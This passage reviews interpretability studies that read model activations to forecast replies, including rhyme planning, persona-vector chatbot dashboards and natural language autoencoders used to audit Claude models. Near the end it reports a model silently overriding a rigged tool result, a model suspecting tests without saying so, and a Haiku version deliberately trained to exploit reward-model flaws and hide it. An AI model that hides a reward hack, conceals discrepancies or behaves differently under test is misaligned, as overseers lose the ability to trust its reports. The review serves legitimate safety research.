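Most of this evidence lacks very long replies, the ones for which a warning about length would be most useful. Merzouk and colleagues left out any reply that reached 1,024 tokens, which for Llama removed 14% of the test replies to the multiple-choice questions and 31% of those to the long reasoning problems. Dong and colleagues used a limit of 1,000 tokens.

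A length forecast also goes out of date. Merzouk and colleagues trained another probe to estimate, at every token of a reply, how many tokens were left, and compared it with counting down from the pre-reply forecast. The updated estimates were more accurate by more than one token in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and task. In Qwen3 4B, the estimate jumped by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", a word that often comes before it reconsiders an answer. The researchers point out that the probe may just have learned that "Wait" tends to come before long passages, but even then, a forecast made before the reply could not have allowed for the change of course.

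They tested transfer between tasks only with this second probe. Probes trained on ordinary tasks beat the best constant guess for a new task in 29 of 44 cases, and probes trained on counting did so in 2 of 28. Some failures were large. A Llama probe trained on the long reasoning problems missed by 108 tokens on school mathematics, where the constant guess missed by 70. Dong and colleagues found that correlations fell less than accuracy when they changed datasets, so a probe may still rank new replies by length even when its token estimates are badly wrong.

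### Spotting a refusal in one step

Some replies, such as greetings, answers to "thank you" and refusals, are nearly interchangeable with others of their kind. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) tried to recognise these replies after one step of generation. They used the first token's log-probabilities rather than the activations themselves. These measure how likely each token in the vocabulary is to start the reply. They are computed from the final activation at the end of the prompt, so using them is close to reading the activations before the reply. They contain much less information than the activations, but some companies provide some of them for models whose activations they keep private.

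The researchers collected about 3,000 chats in four groups: harmful requests, messages of thanks, greetings and everything else. To classify a new chat, their program found the three chats with the most similar lists of next-token probabilities and chose the most common group among them. Its accuracy was between 99.4% and 99.8% for five open models. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which return only the 20 most likely tokens, it was 97.4% and 97.9%. Two of the open models normally reason before they answer, so the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section to make the next token part of the answer.

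These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the labels came from the kind of prompt and not from what the model wrote. A harmful request counted as a refusal even if the model complied. There was also no text baseline, and a program could recognise "Thank you for your help!" without a language model. Two smaller observations are better evidence that the signal reflects the reply. Some prompts in the "everything else" group lacked the text they referred to, such as a request to translate "the sentence below" with no sentence there. Their lists resembled those for refusals, which is consistent with the model having to explain that it could not help. The researchers also sent the same user message asking for a Black Forest cake recipe with and without an instruction forbidding the model to give one, and the instruction moved the list towards those for refusals.

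The system still has to process the whole prompt and compute one set of probabilities, but it could then avoid generating the rest of the reply by stopping, sending a stock answer or passing the chat to a cheaper model. Kainan and Zychlinski propose these uses without measuring how much money or time they would save. Such replies are also easy to recognize from opening words like "I'm sorry" or "You're welcome", whereas a cold or pompous answer can start with the same word as a friendly one.

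### From readable to used

None of these forecasts shows that the model relies on the information the probe reads. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" for this reason. Adding their length direction to Llama's activations did change the average reply from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283, depending on the strength and sign of the addition. But they did not try random directions for comparison, and adding a direction can change a reply even if the model never uses that direction in normal operation.

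As a harder test of the animal forecast, Hanna and Ameisen checked whether the choice of animal depended on the activations at the prompt's last token. They paired prompts that had led to different animals and replaced the first prompt's last-token activations with the second's at every layer. The second prompt's animal then appeared in the first prompt's story in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and in most cases the animal did not change. The effect was stronger in Llama 3 8B than in the others, but still small.

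The probe could succeed even though the swap failed, because after the swap the model could still attend to every earlier token of the original prompt, including the opening of the story. The last token seems to hold a summary that is good enough for a forecast, while the choice of animal depends mainly on what the model stored elsewhere. A probe can therefore predict a reply correctly from activations that don't determine it. This matters when someone edits the activations to change the reply, or when the summary doesn't match whatever determines the reply.

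### Planned rhymes in Claude

The best-known evidence that a model does use such information comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model, the first line of a couplet, about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's second line compared his hunger to "a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing the line and looking for a rhyme when it reached the end.

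To study Claude's internal computation, the researchers trained a substitute for its feed-forward layers. The substitute consists of 30 million "features", most of which are inactive at any moment and many of which respond to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The line break was the last token of the prompt, so it corresponds to the colon after "Assistant" in a chat.

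The researchers then altered these features in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the earlier wording to fit. When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature taken from another poem, "green" became a likely ending, although it does not rhyme. Making the same change at any other token had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the injected word 70% of the time.

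The "rabbit" features also contributed to the earlier choice of "like", which sets up the comparison. They therefore influenced the words leading up to the line's ending as well as the ending itself, which fits the ordinary meaning of "plan" better than a successful forecast does.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their substitute model may have missed some features, or Claude may not always plan. They say that their case studies are successes selected from a larger number of attempts, and that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Outsiders cannot repeat the work on Claude. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for using open models in *What's the plan?*.

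### The rhyme at the line break in open models

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the information a probe can read from a model's activations with the information the model uses. They studied 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. To measure what a probe can read, they had each model complete rhyming couplets and trained linear probes on 1,000 of them to predict the final word from the activation at the line break. They tested the probes on 200 more.

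The final word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on how common each word is, so rhyme can be predicted unusually far ahead. Ma and Rui also trained probes at the first token of the second line. In the largest model of each family, these did clearly worse than the probes at the line break, which suggests that the rhyme is not equally available at every position. The difference was present at every size of Gemma 3 and grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In the Llama and Qwen models up to 8 billion parameters, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

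To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "doom" and "dread". They ran one prompt while replacing the activations at a single token with those from the other, and counted how often the second line took the other prompt's rhyme. In one successful case, the swap turned a line that should have rhymed with "doom" into one about a creaking bed. With activations replaced at every layer, the results for six of the models were:

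| Model | Rhyme stands out at the line break | New rhyme after a swap at the last word | New rhyme after a swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Not clearly | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not clearly | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Yes | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 85% | 67% |

The activation at the line break had much influence on the rhyme only in Gemma 3 27B. In each of the other 13 models, swapping that activation produced the new rhyme in at most 7% of cases. Those models evidently get the rhyme for later tokens from the last word of the first line and make little use of the copy at the line break. Model size does not explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than Gemma 3 27B.

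Swapping one layer at a time showed how Gemma 3 27B differs. In the early layers, only a swap at the last word changed the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, the effect of that swap dropped sharply and the effect of a swap at the line break rose, peaking at 63% at layer 33. The 95% interval for this peak is wide, from 48% to 78%, because there were only five pairs of prompts.

The controls make it unlikely that just any disturbance to the activation would have produced the new rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the last word with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather, and the new rhyme almost never appeared. For the line break, they used a different check based on five attention heads (units within an attention layer that each copy information separately) that read strongly from the last word. When they passed only the new rhyme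 information through these five heads, the line took the new rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the rate they got by replacing the whole activation. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

They also repeated the comparison by steering with difference-of-means vectors, using ten rhyme sounds and far more prompts. Steering at the line break between layers 30 and 40 of Gemma 3 27B produced the intended rhyme 85% to 95% of the time. Steering there again had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Because the two methods gave similar results on different sets of prompts, the small number of pairs in the swapping experiment is less of a worry.

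Maar and colleagues reached a similar result by steering 23 open models, none with more than 32 billion parameters. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all of them, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B. Claude 3.5 Haiku is therefore not the only model in which activations at the line break affect the rhyme. More often, though, a reading at the end of the prompt seems only to correlate with the rhyme.

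### Whether models write towards the rhyme

A model could store a rhyming word early and still write the rest of the line without taking it into account. Hanna and Ameisen therefore call this planning only if the stored information causes the model to write the word later and also shapes the text in between so that the word fits.

In one simple test, a model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to write "a" or "an" before it names the profession. Qwen3 14B usually wrote "an", as "accountant" requires. Its features for the coming word helped cause this, since switching them off made "an" less likely. The smallest Qwen3 models always wrote "a".

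Studies disagree about couplets. Maar and colleagues took second lines that models had written, removed the last word, and had the same model finish each line without seeing the first one. The original rhyme came back more often than chance in every model, which suggests that the middle of the line had been leading up to it. When they had steered the model towards a new rhyme, that rhyme came back about as often. In one example from Gemma 2 9B, steering changed a line about soaring "where true joy will sing" to one about soaring "bathed in a golden light".

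Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen3 models in a similar way, by changing features for the rhyme's sound at the end of the first line. The 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models then used the new rhyme in up to about 40% of couplets. Without steering, they rhymed correctly in at most about 60%. Steering also changed the wording of the second line, but this did not seem to make the new rhyme easier to reach. With the steering still on, a model was as likely to end its original second line with the new rhyme as it was to end the rewritten line with it. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models choose a rhyme sound ahead of time but do little to prepare for it.

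The two tests may disagree because Maar and colleagues removed every other source of the rhyme, so even a weak hint in the wording could be detected. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on, and strong steering towards a rhyme could hide such a hint. Either way, the preparation in these open models is modest, and both studies found that it increases with model size. The largest models steered had 32 billion parameters in Maar and colleagues' study and 14 billion in Hanna and Ameisen's, so neither study provides much evidence about the strongest current models.

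### What carries over to style

None of these experiments tried to forecast emotional tone, formality, warmth or writing style. Length, steps and rhyme are easier targets because a program can label them in thousands of replies without error. To label warmth or formality, a researcher would need human ratings, or a model's ratings checked against human ones.

Researchers could readily apply these methods to tone. Sampling ten replies to each prompt, as Merzouk and colleagues did, would show how much the warmth of a reply varies by chance, which limits how accurate any forecast could be. A text baseline would matter even more than it does for length, since a formal message probably tends to get a formal answer. To test whether the model uses the activation at the Assistant colon to set its tone, a researcher could swap only that activation between a prompt that gets a warm reply and one that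 gets a cold reply. Many steering experiments instead add an emotion vector throughout the reply, which shows that the vector can change the text but not that the activation at the colon normally does. The results on animals and rhymes suggest that the swap could easily fail to change the tone even when the forecast is accurate.

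## Showing people a forecast of their chatbot's personality

Apps such as Character.AI let people create chatbots by writing a system prompt, instructions that the model processes before any conversation begins. People can't easily tell in advance how a chatbot will behave from its prompt. An instruction to be supportive, for example, might lead to a chatbot that agrees with everything. In their *Neural Transparency* study, Karny and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab used the model's internal activations on the system prompt to chart the chatbot's likely personality, and tested the chart on ordinary users. The users liked it, but it is unclear whether it helped them.

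### From a system prompt to a chart

The tool scores eight traits: empathy, sociability, encouragement, humour, formality, toxicity, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each trait has an opposite, such as "honest" for sycophancy and "serious" for humour. The model is Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough for the tool to produce a chart quickly.

For each trait, the researchers had Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model, write five pairs of contrasting system prompts. For empathy, for example, one prompt asks for compassion and genuine care, and the other asks for detachment and a focus on facts alone. Haiku also wrote 40 situations, such as a close friend losing a job. Llama replied to each situation under each of the ten prompts, giving 400 replies per trait. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, rated how strongly each reply showed the trait on a scale from 0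 to 100. The researchers kept replies to the "trait" prompts only if they scored above 50, and replies to the "opposite" prompts only if below 50.

They then averaged the activations over all tokens in each remaining reply. The persona vector is the difference between the mean for replies that showed the trait and the mean for replies that showed its opposite.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers turn base models into assistants, describes the same recipe and two main uses for the resulting vector. One is steering the model with the vector multiplied by a strength α. In Lambert's example, a model steered towards "evil" gives slightly less ethical advice at α = 0.5, suggests manipulation at 1.5, and writes extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5. The other use is monitoring, which uses the projection at the last token of the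 prompt to predict how strongly the reply will show the trait.

Lambert describes choosing the layer where steering has the most effect. For their tool, Karny and colleagues chose the layer whose scores best matched a set of test prompts, and they report no steering, so there is less evidence that Llama uses their directions. Their method also differs in taking the reading at the last token of the system prompt, before the user had sent a message, so a single forecast had to cover the whole conversation, whatever the user went on to talk about.

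Shorter prompts gave more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and the scores were stable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. The researchers suspect that longer prompts add noise because more activations go into the average, but this explanation does not fit because the score comes from only the last token. That token may reflect the final sentence more than the earlier ones.

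Raw scores also covered a different range for each trait, so the researchers rescaled them. Haiku wrote 50 prompts per trait that were meant to express the trait or its opposite as strongly as possible. The tool divides a positive score by the highest score expected from such prompts, and a negative score by the absolute value of the lowest. Suppose the extremes for empathy were 4 and −2. A prompt that scored 1.2 would get 1.2/4 = 0.3, and the chart would show 30% for "empathetic" and 0% for "unempathetic". A prompt that scored −0.6 would get 30% for "unempathetic". These percentages measure how close a prompt comes to the most extreme ones Haiku wrote, not what share of the replies will be empathetic.

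The chart is a sunburst, a ring of wedges that extend further outwards for higher scores. Desirable traits are green, harmful ones red and neutral ones grey. Hovering over a wedge shows a short description and the percentage.

### What the validation measured

To test the scores, Karny and colleagues used Haiku to write 25 more system prompts per trait, five at each level from 1 to 5. For example, they might request a prompt for an assistant that expresses empathy at level 4. They then fitted a straight line relating the requested levels to the persona scores. R-squared was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity, 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination.

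These figures measure how well the scores recover the level that Haiku was asked to write, not how well they predict replies. A prompt for a warm and caring friend could score high on empathy and match its requested level even if the resulting chatbot answered every message with a curt list. To validate the scores as forecasts, the researchers would have had to run the chatbots and rate their replies.

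The check was fairly easy to pass, even as a test of the prompts. Haiku wrote both the prompts used to build the vectors and the test prompts, so the two sets probably share some vocabulary. The researchers also used the test prompts to choose the best layer, which makes the reported values somewhat too high.

They attribute the weak result for hallucination to how hard it was to elicit consistently. Llama's refusals may also have left fewer usable examples for the safety-related traits. But it is odd to predict hallucination from a system prompt, because chatbots usually make things up without being told to, and whether they do depends heavily on the question. The chart showed hallucination the same way as the other traits, so users had no reason to treat that forecast with more caution.

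### Eighty people and their chatbots

The researchers recruited 80 people in the United States through the online study platform Prolific. Each wrote a system prompt for a chatbot that would give emotional support in difficult times, then rated how strongly they expected the chatbot to show each trait. Then 42 participants saw the chart, and the other 38 saw only a list of definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat and could go back and change the prompt.

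Participants' expectations were related to the persona scores, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy, but the two differed significantly for 11 of the 15 trait labels that the researchers could analyse. (No prompt scored above zero for "toxic".) Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious. Karny and colleagues conclude that users are too optimistic about what their prompts will do.

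The scores could be wrong just as easily as people's expectations, because the "actual" values were the tool's own readings and nobody rated how the chatbots behaved. A prompt reaches 100% only if it matches the most extreme examples, so someone who asks for an empathetic chatbot and expects a 9 out of 10 will usually appear to have overestimated. The method also doesn't subtract a baseline. Hollowell found that emotion vectors have offsets that raise or lower every score, and a similar offset here could make nearly all prompts look "serious", the trait with the largest discrepancy. The count of 11 is also inflated, because "funny" and "serious" are opposite ends of one scale, as are "honest" and "sycophantic", and "casual" and "formal". The researchers mention that their coarse rating scale may have made the expectations look more extreme than they were.

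The chart made little difference to what participants did:

| Average per participant | Without chart | With chart |
|---|---|---|
| Different system prompts written | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| Messages sent | 9.13 | 8.19 |
| Satisfaction with the chatbot's character (out of 7) | 5.97 | 6.21 |
| Trust in the chatbot (out of 7) | 5.13 | 5.60 |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant. The final chatbots had similar persona scores in both groups, and participants who had seen the chart were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They still rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to see it again.

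With 80 participants, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only fairly large effects, around 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed smaller benefits. It also could not show whether the chart made people's predictions more accurate, because participants rated the traits only before the chart appeared. Afterwards they reported only how well they thought they could predict the chatbot.

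Karny and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy, since almost any reasonable prompt produces an acceptable emotional-support chatbot. Consistent with this, most participants were satisfied with their chatbot and wrote only one or two prompts, so they had little reason to check the chart for ways to improve it. The researchers also think that people may need several sessions to learn to use the chart, or a feature that makes them stop and think about what it shows. They propose highlighting the words in a prompt that contributed most to a score. Some participants said that ten minutes was too short.

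### More trust, for uncertain reasons

The evidence that the chart increased trust is weaker than it first appears. The p-value was .042, so a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the chart had no effect. But this was the only significant result among ten questionnaire comparisons, and the researchers do not report correcting for multiple comparisons. The group that would see the chart also started out slightly more trusting. The published test statistics imply a gap of about 0.29 standard deviations beforehand and 0.46 afterwards. The change in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .437), so the chart may have had little or no effect on trust.

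If the chart did raise trust, that may not be good for users. Karny and colleagues suggest that participants trusted their chatbots more because they could see evidence of how a prompt affects the model. They find it reassuring that participants did not also become more confident in predicting behaviour, and argue that such a chart can support informed consent even when behaviour remains hard to anticipate. However, trust protects users only when it is higher for chatbots that deserve it. A chart that raised trust in every chatbot would make people more likely to accept flattery and false claims, and someone looking for emotional support may be especially vulnerable to both. Sycophancy and hallucination, the traits most relevant to this risk, were also among the three with the weakest validation.

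One participant had asked for truth and honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot did not prioritise them, and then received false information. This person would have been right to be careful after seeing the chart, but a single case cannot show that the chart predicts such failures.

Research on other kinds of explanation gives little reason to assume that users will respond so sensibly. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people saw which parts of an input had influenced a model. Explanations helped people trust language models to the right degree in some studies and made them trust too much in others. Even machine learning practitioners relied too heavily on such tools and used them for unsuitable purposes.

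### Readings that change during a conversation

A forecast made from the system prompt cannot account for what happens later in the conversation. Lambert describes a conversation in which a simulated user in emotional distress gradually drew Llama 3.3 70B away from its usual role. By the sixteenth turn, the model wrote that it wanted to be the user's only connection.

The MIT team therefore built a display that updates after every message. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, tested it on 246 people. It uses Llama 3.1 8B and takes its reading at the last token of the user's message, before the reply begins. The traits are empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romance, sophistication and how robotic the chatbot is. For an activation a and a persona vector v, the score is now

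s = (a · v) / ||v||²

which expresses the projection in multiples of the vector's own length. In the earlier three-number example, the vector had length 3 and the first prompt had a projection of 7/3, so its score would be 7/9.

The researchers used 100 test prompts per trait, at ten levels, and obtained an R-squared of at least 0.90 for all six traits. Three people rated 60 of the prompts on a ten-point scale, and their ratings were within about one point of the intended level on average, so the prompts expressed roughly the intended amount of each trait. However, the researchers did not compare the scores with ratings of ordinary replies.

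In simulated conversations, the researchers also sent messages designed to bring out each trait. The scores moved in the intended direction, but by very different amounts. With a standard assistant, these messages raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average and the sycophancy score by only 0.06, so the display may not give users much warning of sycophancy.

Every participant had two ten-minute chats, one with a helpful assistant and one with a bold role-playing character. Nobody saw a display in the first chat. In the second, 81 people again saw none, 85 saw a fixed chart based on the system prompt, and 80 saw a chart that updated with every message, along with a history of each trait and an alert for the largest change. Participants rated the six traits before and after each chat. The researchers measured the distance between those ratings and the tool's scores with

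error = √[((r_1 − s_1)² + … + (r_6 − s_6)²) / 6]

where r is a participant's rating of a trait and s is the tool's score for it, both on a scale from −1 to 1.

The main test compared people's ratings after the chat with the average scores over the whole conversation. The error was 0.36 standard deviations lower for people who saw either display than for those who saw none, and 0.32 standard deviations lower with the updating display than with the fixed chart. So people without technical training can follow such a display and use it to judge a chatbot's personality.

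It is unclear whether these participants' judgement was any better. Karny and colleagues describe them as better calibrated, but again used the tool's own scores as the standard, and the participants had been looking at those scores. The researchers reply that nobody could copy the answer from the screen, because each chart showed a single moment and the task was to judge the entire conversation. That rules out simple copying, but people can still roughly average the scores they have seen, and the updating display made this easier by keeping a history.

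In the first chat, which had no display, talking to the chatbot moved people's ratings further from the scores. The error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing character. Karny and colleagues take this as evidence that a model's replies conceal its internal state. It could also mean that the scores are a poor measure of how the replies come across, since the participants had just spent ten minutes reading them. The study had no independent ratings of the replies, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

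The disagreement is clearest for one participant, who asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and becoming an audiobook narrator. The participant ignored the display, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. The researchers treat this as a serious error by the participant, but tone is how a reply comes across to a reader, so a forecast of tone should predict the participant's impression, and this score did not.

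The mismatch may come from how the researchers built the empathy vector. They derived its negative end from prompts that require detachment and a focus on facts, so practical advice might score as unempathetic even when the chatbot words it kindly. For another participant, the chatbot's score fell from +0.08 to −0.65 after a question about retirement accounts. The lower score matched the participant's impression that the chatbot was robotic and uncaring.

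Karny and colleagues prefer activations to text because activations might reveal an intention to flatter the user that isn't visible in the model's answer. This is a good reason to monitor activations for concealed behaviour, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the next reply will sound kind.

The effect on trust also differed from that in the 2025 study. Among people who never saw a display, trust rose by 0.27 points over the study and self-rated ability to predict the chatbot rose by 0.41, both on seven-point scales. Neither rose significantly among those who saw one. The researchers conclude that the display curbed overconfidence, but they do not report directly comparing the changes between groups. A significant rise in one group and none in the others does not prove that the groups differed. It is unclear from the two studies whether such displays raise trust, lower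 it or do neither.

They also warn that a company could secretly lower the displayed level of sycophancy to make its chatbot's answers look more reliable. Users could not detect this because they cannot inspect the activations.

### A display that users could check

An earlier dashboard avoided part of this problem by showing people something they already knew. Weaver (2025) recounts in *Inside the Black Box* that the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas once asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a formal work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man, then switched to feminine forms when she suggested a dress. Viégas and her colleague Martin Wattenberg wondered what else a chatbot infers about its user.

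Chen, Wu and colleagues at Harvard (*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, 2024) trained probes to read a Llama model's internal representation of the user's age, gender, education and social class. Their dashboard, TalkTuner, displayed the model's guesses beside the chat and updated them as the conversation went on. In a study with 19 participants, the guesses were 78% accurate after six turns, and participants' trust depended on how accurate the guesses about them were.

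People know their own age and education, so a wrong guess about either gives them good reason to doubt the display, and their trust could therefore follow its accuracy. A persona score is much harder to check, because a user who disagrees with it can't tell whether the score is wrong or the chatbot has a trait that its replies don't show.

TalkTuner also had controls that let users change the model's internal representation of them and see how its answers changed. This form of steering gave users some direct evidence that the answers depended on the representation being read. People seem to want such evidence. Before building their own tool, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students, who used a technique that converts a model's intermediate activations into words. Several asked, unprompted, for a way to test whether the model used what they were seeing.

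Some of TalkTuner's users felt watched even though they could check the readings, and the display raised worries about privacy. One user would still rather see and adjust the model's assumptions than have them hidden. Viégas and Wattenberg also brought the dashboard to a 2025 workshop on AI interpretability. Weaver reports that participants there said some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight and that simple displays can obscure how a complex system works.

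### Public tools

According to *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026), interfaces to the internal states of models have so far mainly served auditors and safety researchers. Many of these interfaces are on Neuronpedia, an open website where anyone can search more than 50 million internal features and vectors and use them to steer models. The site hosts a demonstration of the "Assistant Axis", a direction that separates a model's usual assistant character from other roles it can play. Karny and colleagues point out that a single axis gives users a broad impression of a model's behaviour but does not let them judge a range of traits.

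*AI Mood Ring* is the public tool closest to a tone display. It colours each token of a reply from Qwen3 14B by whichever of seven emotions is strongest. Its makers built the vectors from contrasting system prompts, much as Karny and colleagues did, and removed what the emotions had in common. They ran 100 prompts in each of five categories. Poetry produced far more "sad" tokens than the other categories, while a set of harmful requests raised both "fear" and "joy".

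The colours require caution because the tool always picks the highest-scoring emotion, even if every emotion is weak, and does not correct for the offsets that can make one emotion score highest on almost any text. The scoring formula also favours some emotions because it multiplies the activation by vectors of different lengths, taken from different layers. The makers describe the tool as a fun weekend project and say they did little rigorous testing. It colours tokens as the model generates them, so it does not forecast a reply.

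No published study appears to have tested how ordinary users respond to a display of emotion vectors. In the nearest recent experiment, 61 people without a technical background learned about language models using either Lincroft and colleagues' new tool or an existing educational website. The test of what they had learned was inconclusive, but 21 of the 32 people who used the tool tried prompts of their own, compared with one of the 29 who used the website. Many non-experts will experiment on a model if they have a way to do so, which would let them compare a forecast with several actual replies before deciding how much to trust it.

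## How AI developers use readings of internal states

Outside research, the people who read a model's activations are mostly its developers. In 2026 Anthropic used such readings to audit new Claude models before release and to find faults in their training. It took some of these readings at the last token before the reply, where a tone forecast would be made, but used them to study the model, not to tell users what tone to expect. Most other readings in practical use come from the reply or from the steps an agent takes.

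### Turning an activation into words

A vector for "calm" measures only calmness, so someone has to decide in advance what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this by turning an activation into a few short paragraphs of text.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a short prompt with the activation inserted where one token's list of numbers would normally go, and writes a description of the activation. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the description omits something important, the rebuilt activation will be wrong, so training the pair to reduce the error teaches the verbalizer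 to describe what the activation contains.

With h for the activation, z for its description and AR(z) for the reconstruction, the error is

||h − AR(z)||²

The researchers score the result by the share of variance it explains, where m is the average activation:

1 − (average of ||h − AR(z)||²) / (average of ||h − m||²)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the score would be 0.70. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

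This objective doesn't require readable English, so training could in principle produce a private code between the two models. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and added a penalty that helps keep the descriptions readable. Shuffling a description's points, paraphrasing it or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

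The Opus 4.5 summaries affect how the descriptions read. The researchers asked Opus 4.5 to list the features of a text that a language model would use to predict what comes next. A description may therefore sound like a forecast partly because of training on these summaries, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduced unknown biases.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

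Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one example, the user's message mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. Descriptions of the model's internal activations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five such conversations, each with a different reply language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the reply began and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language.

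Here the method read a feature of the reply from the prompt. But the researchers chose conversations in which they already knew the model had switched languages, so they were diagnosing the switch in hindsight. To judge how well the method predicts a switch, they would also need to know how often the descriptions mention Russian before a reply in English.

In another case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to use a code tool for a sum whose answer is 491, and rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that figure, and a separate method for tracing influence between internal features supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy at that point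 and had not planned to deceive. A reading at the end of the prompt might have revealed the number 491, but probably not that the model would fail to mention the conflict.

The researchers also returned to the couplet about the carrot and the starving rabbit. At the line break, the descriptions for Opus 4.6 mentioned "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words in a description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the activation at the line break. This steering worked about half the time, making the second line end in "mouse" or "house", so the descriptions contain some information that can change the reply. Replacing the activation with one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect in Opus 4.6 but changed the rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

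Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to check whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test without mentioning it. They took 50 random tokens from each reply and counted the conversation if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of conversations counted in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%) also counted, and both were about designing evaluations.

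In the blackmail scenario, by contrast, the model's written output mentioned suspicion of a test more often than the descriptions did. Even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it. The absence of a concept from a description is therefore weak evidence that the model is not representing that concept.

### A hidden motive at the Assistant token

One experiment outside the Opus 4.6 audit took its readings at the same point as a tone forecast would, before the model replied. It used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that scores replies during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Haiku had learned about the flaws from invented documents describing a study at Oxford. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate in them.

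Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the activation at the Assistant token for nine prompts, including a request for a three-ingredient omelette recipe. The autoencoder's descriptions of these activations generally mentioned the reward model's biases more often as the autoencoder trained, and they sometimes named the Oxford study. The state before an ordinary reply could thus reveal a motive that the model had learned to hide. In a larger test, an AI agent that could talk to the model and read the descriptions identified the cause of the model's behaviour without access to the training data.

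The result depended on the layer. The autoencoder that revealed the motive read activations from just before the middle of the model. The output of autoencoders trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the model, where Sofroniew and colleagues take most emotion readings, mentioned specific biases but not the reward model. A layer that works well for detecting emotions may therefore work poorly for detecting something else that shapes the reply.

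### Invented details

The descriptions also contain false statements. To measure how many, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out claims about the original text and check them. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. One description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

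Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. A forecast based only on the colon after "Assistant" could not check whether claims recur. Describing the preceding tokens as well would take more computation, since each description is about 500 tokens long, longer than many replies.

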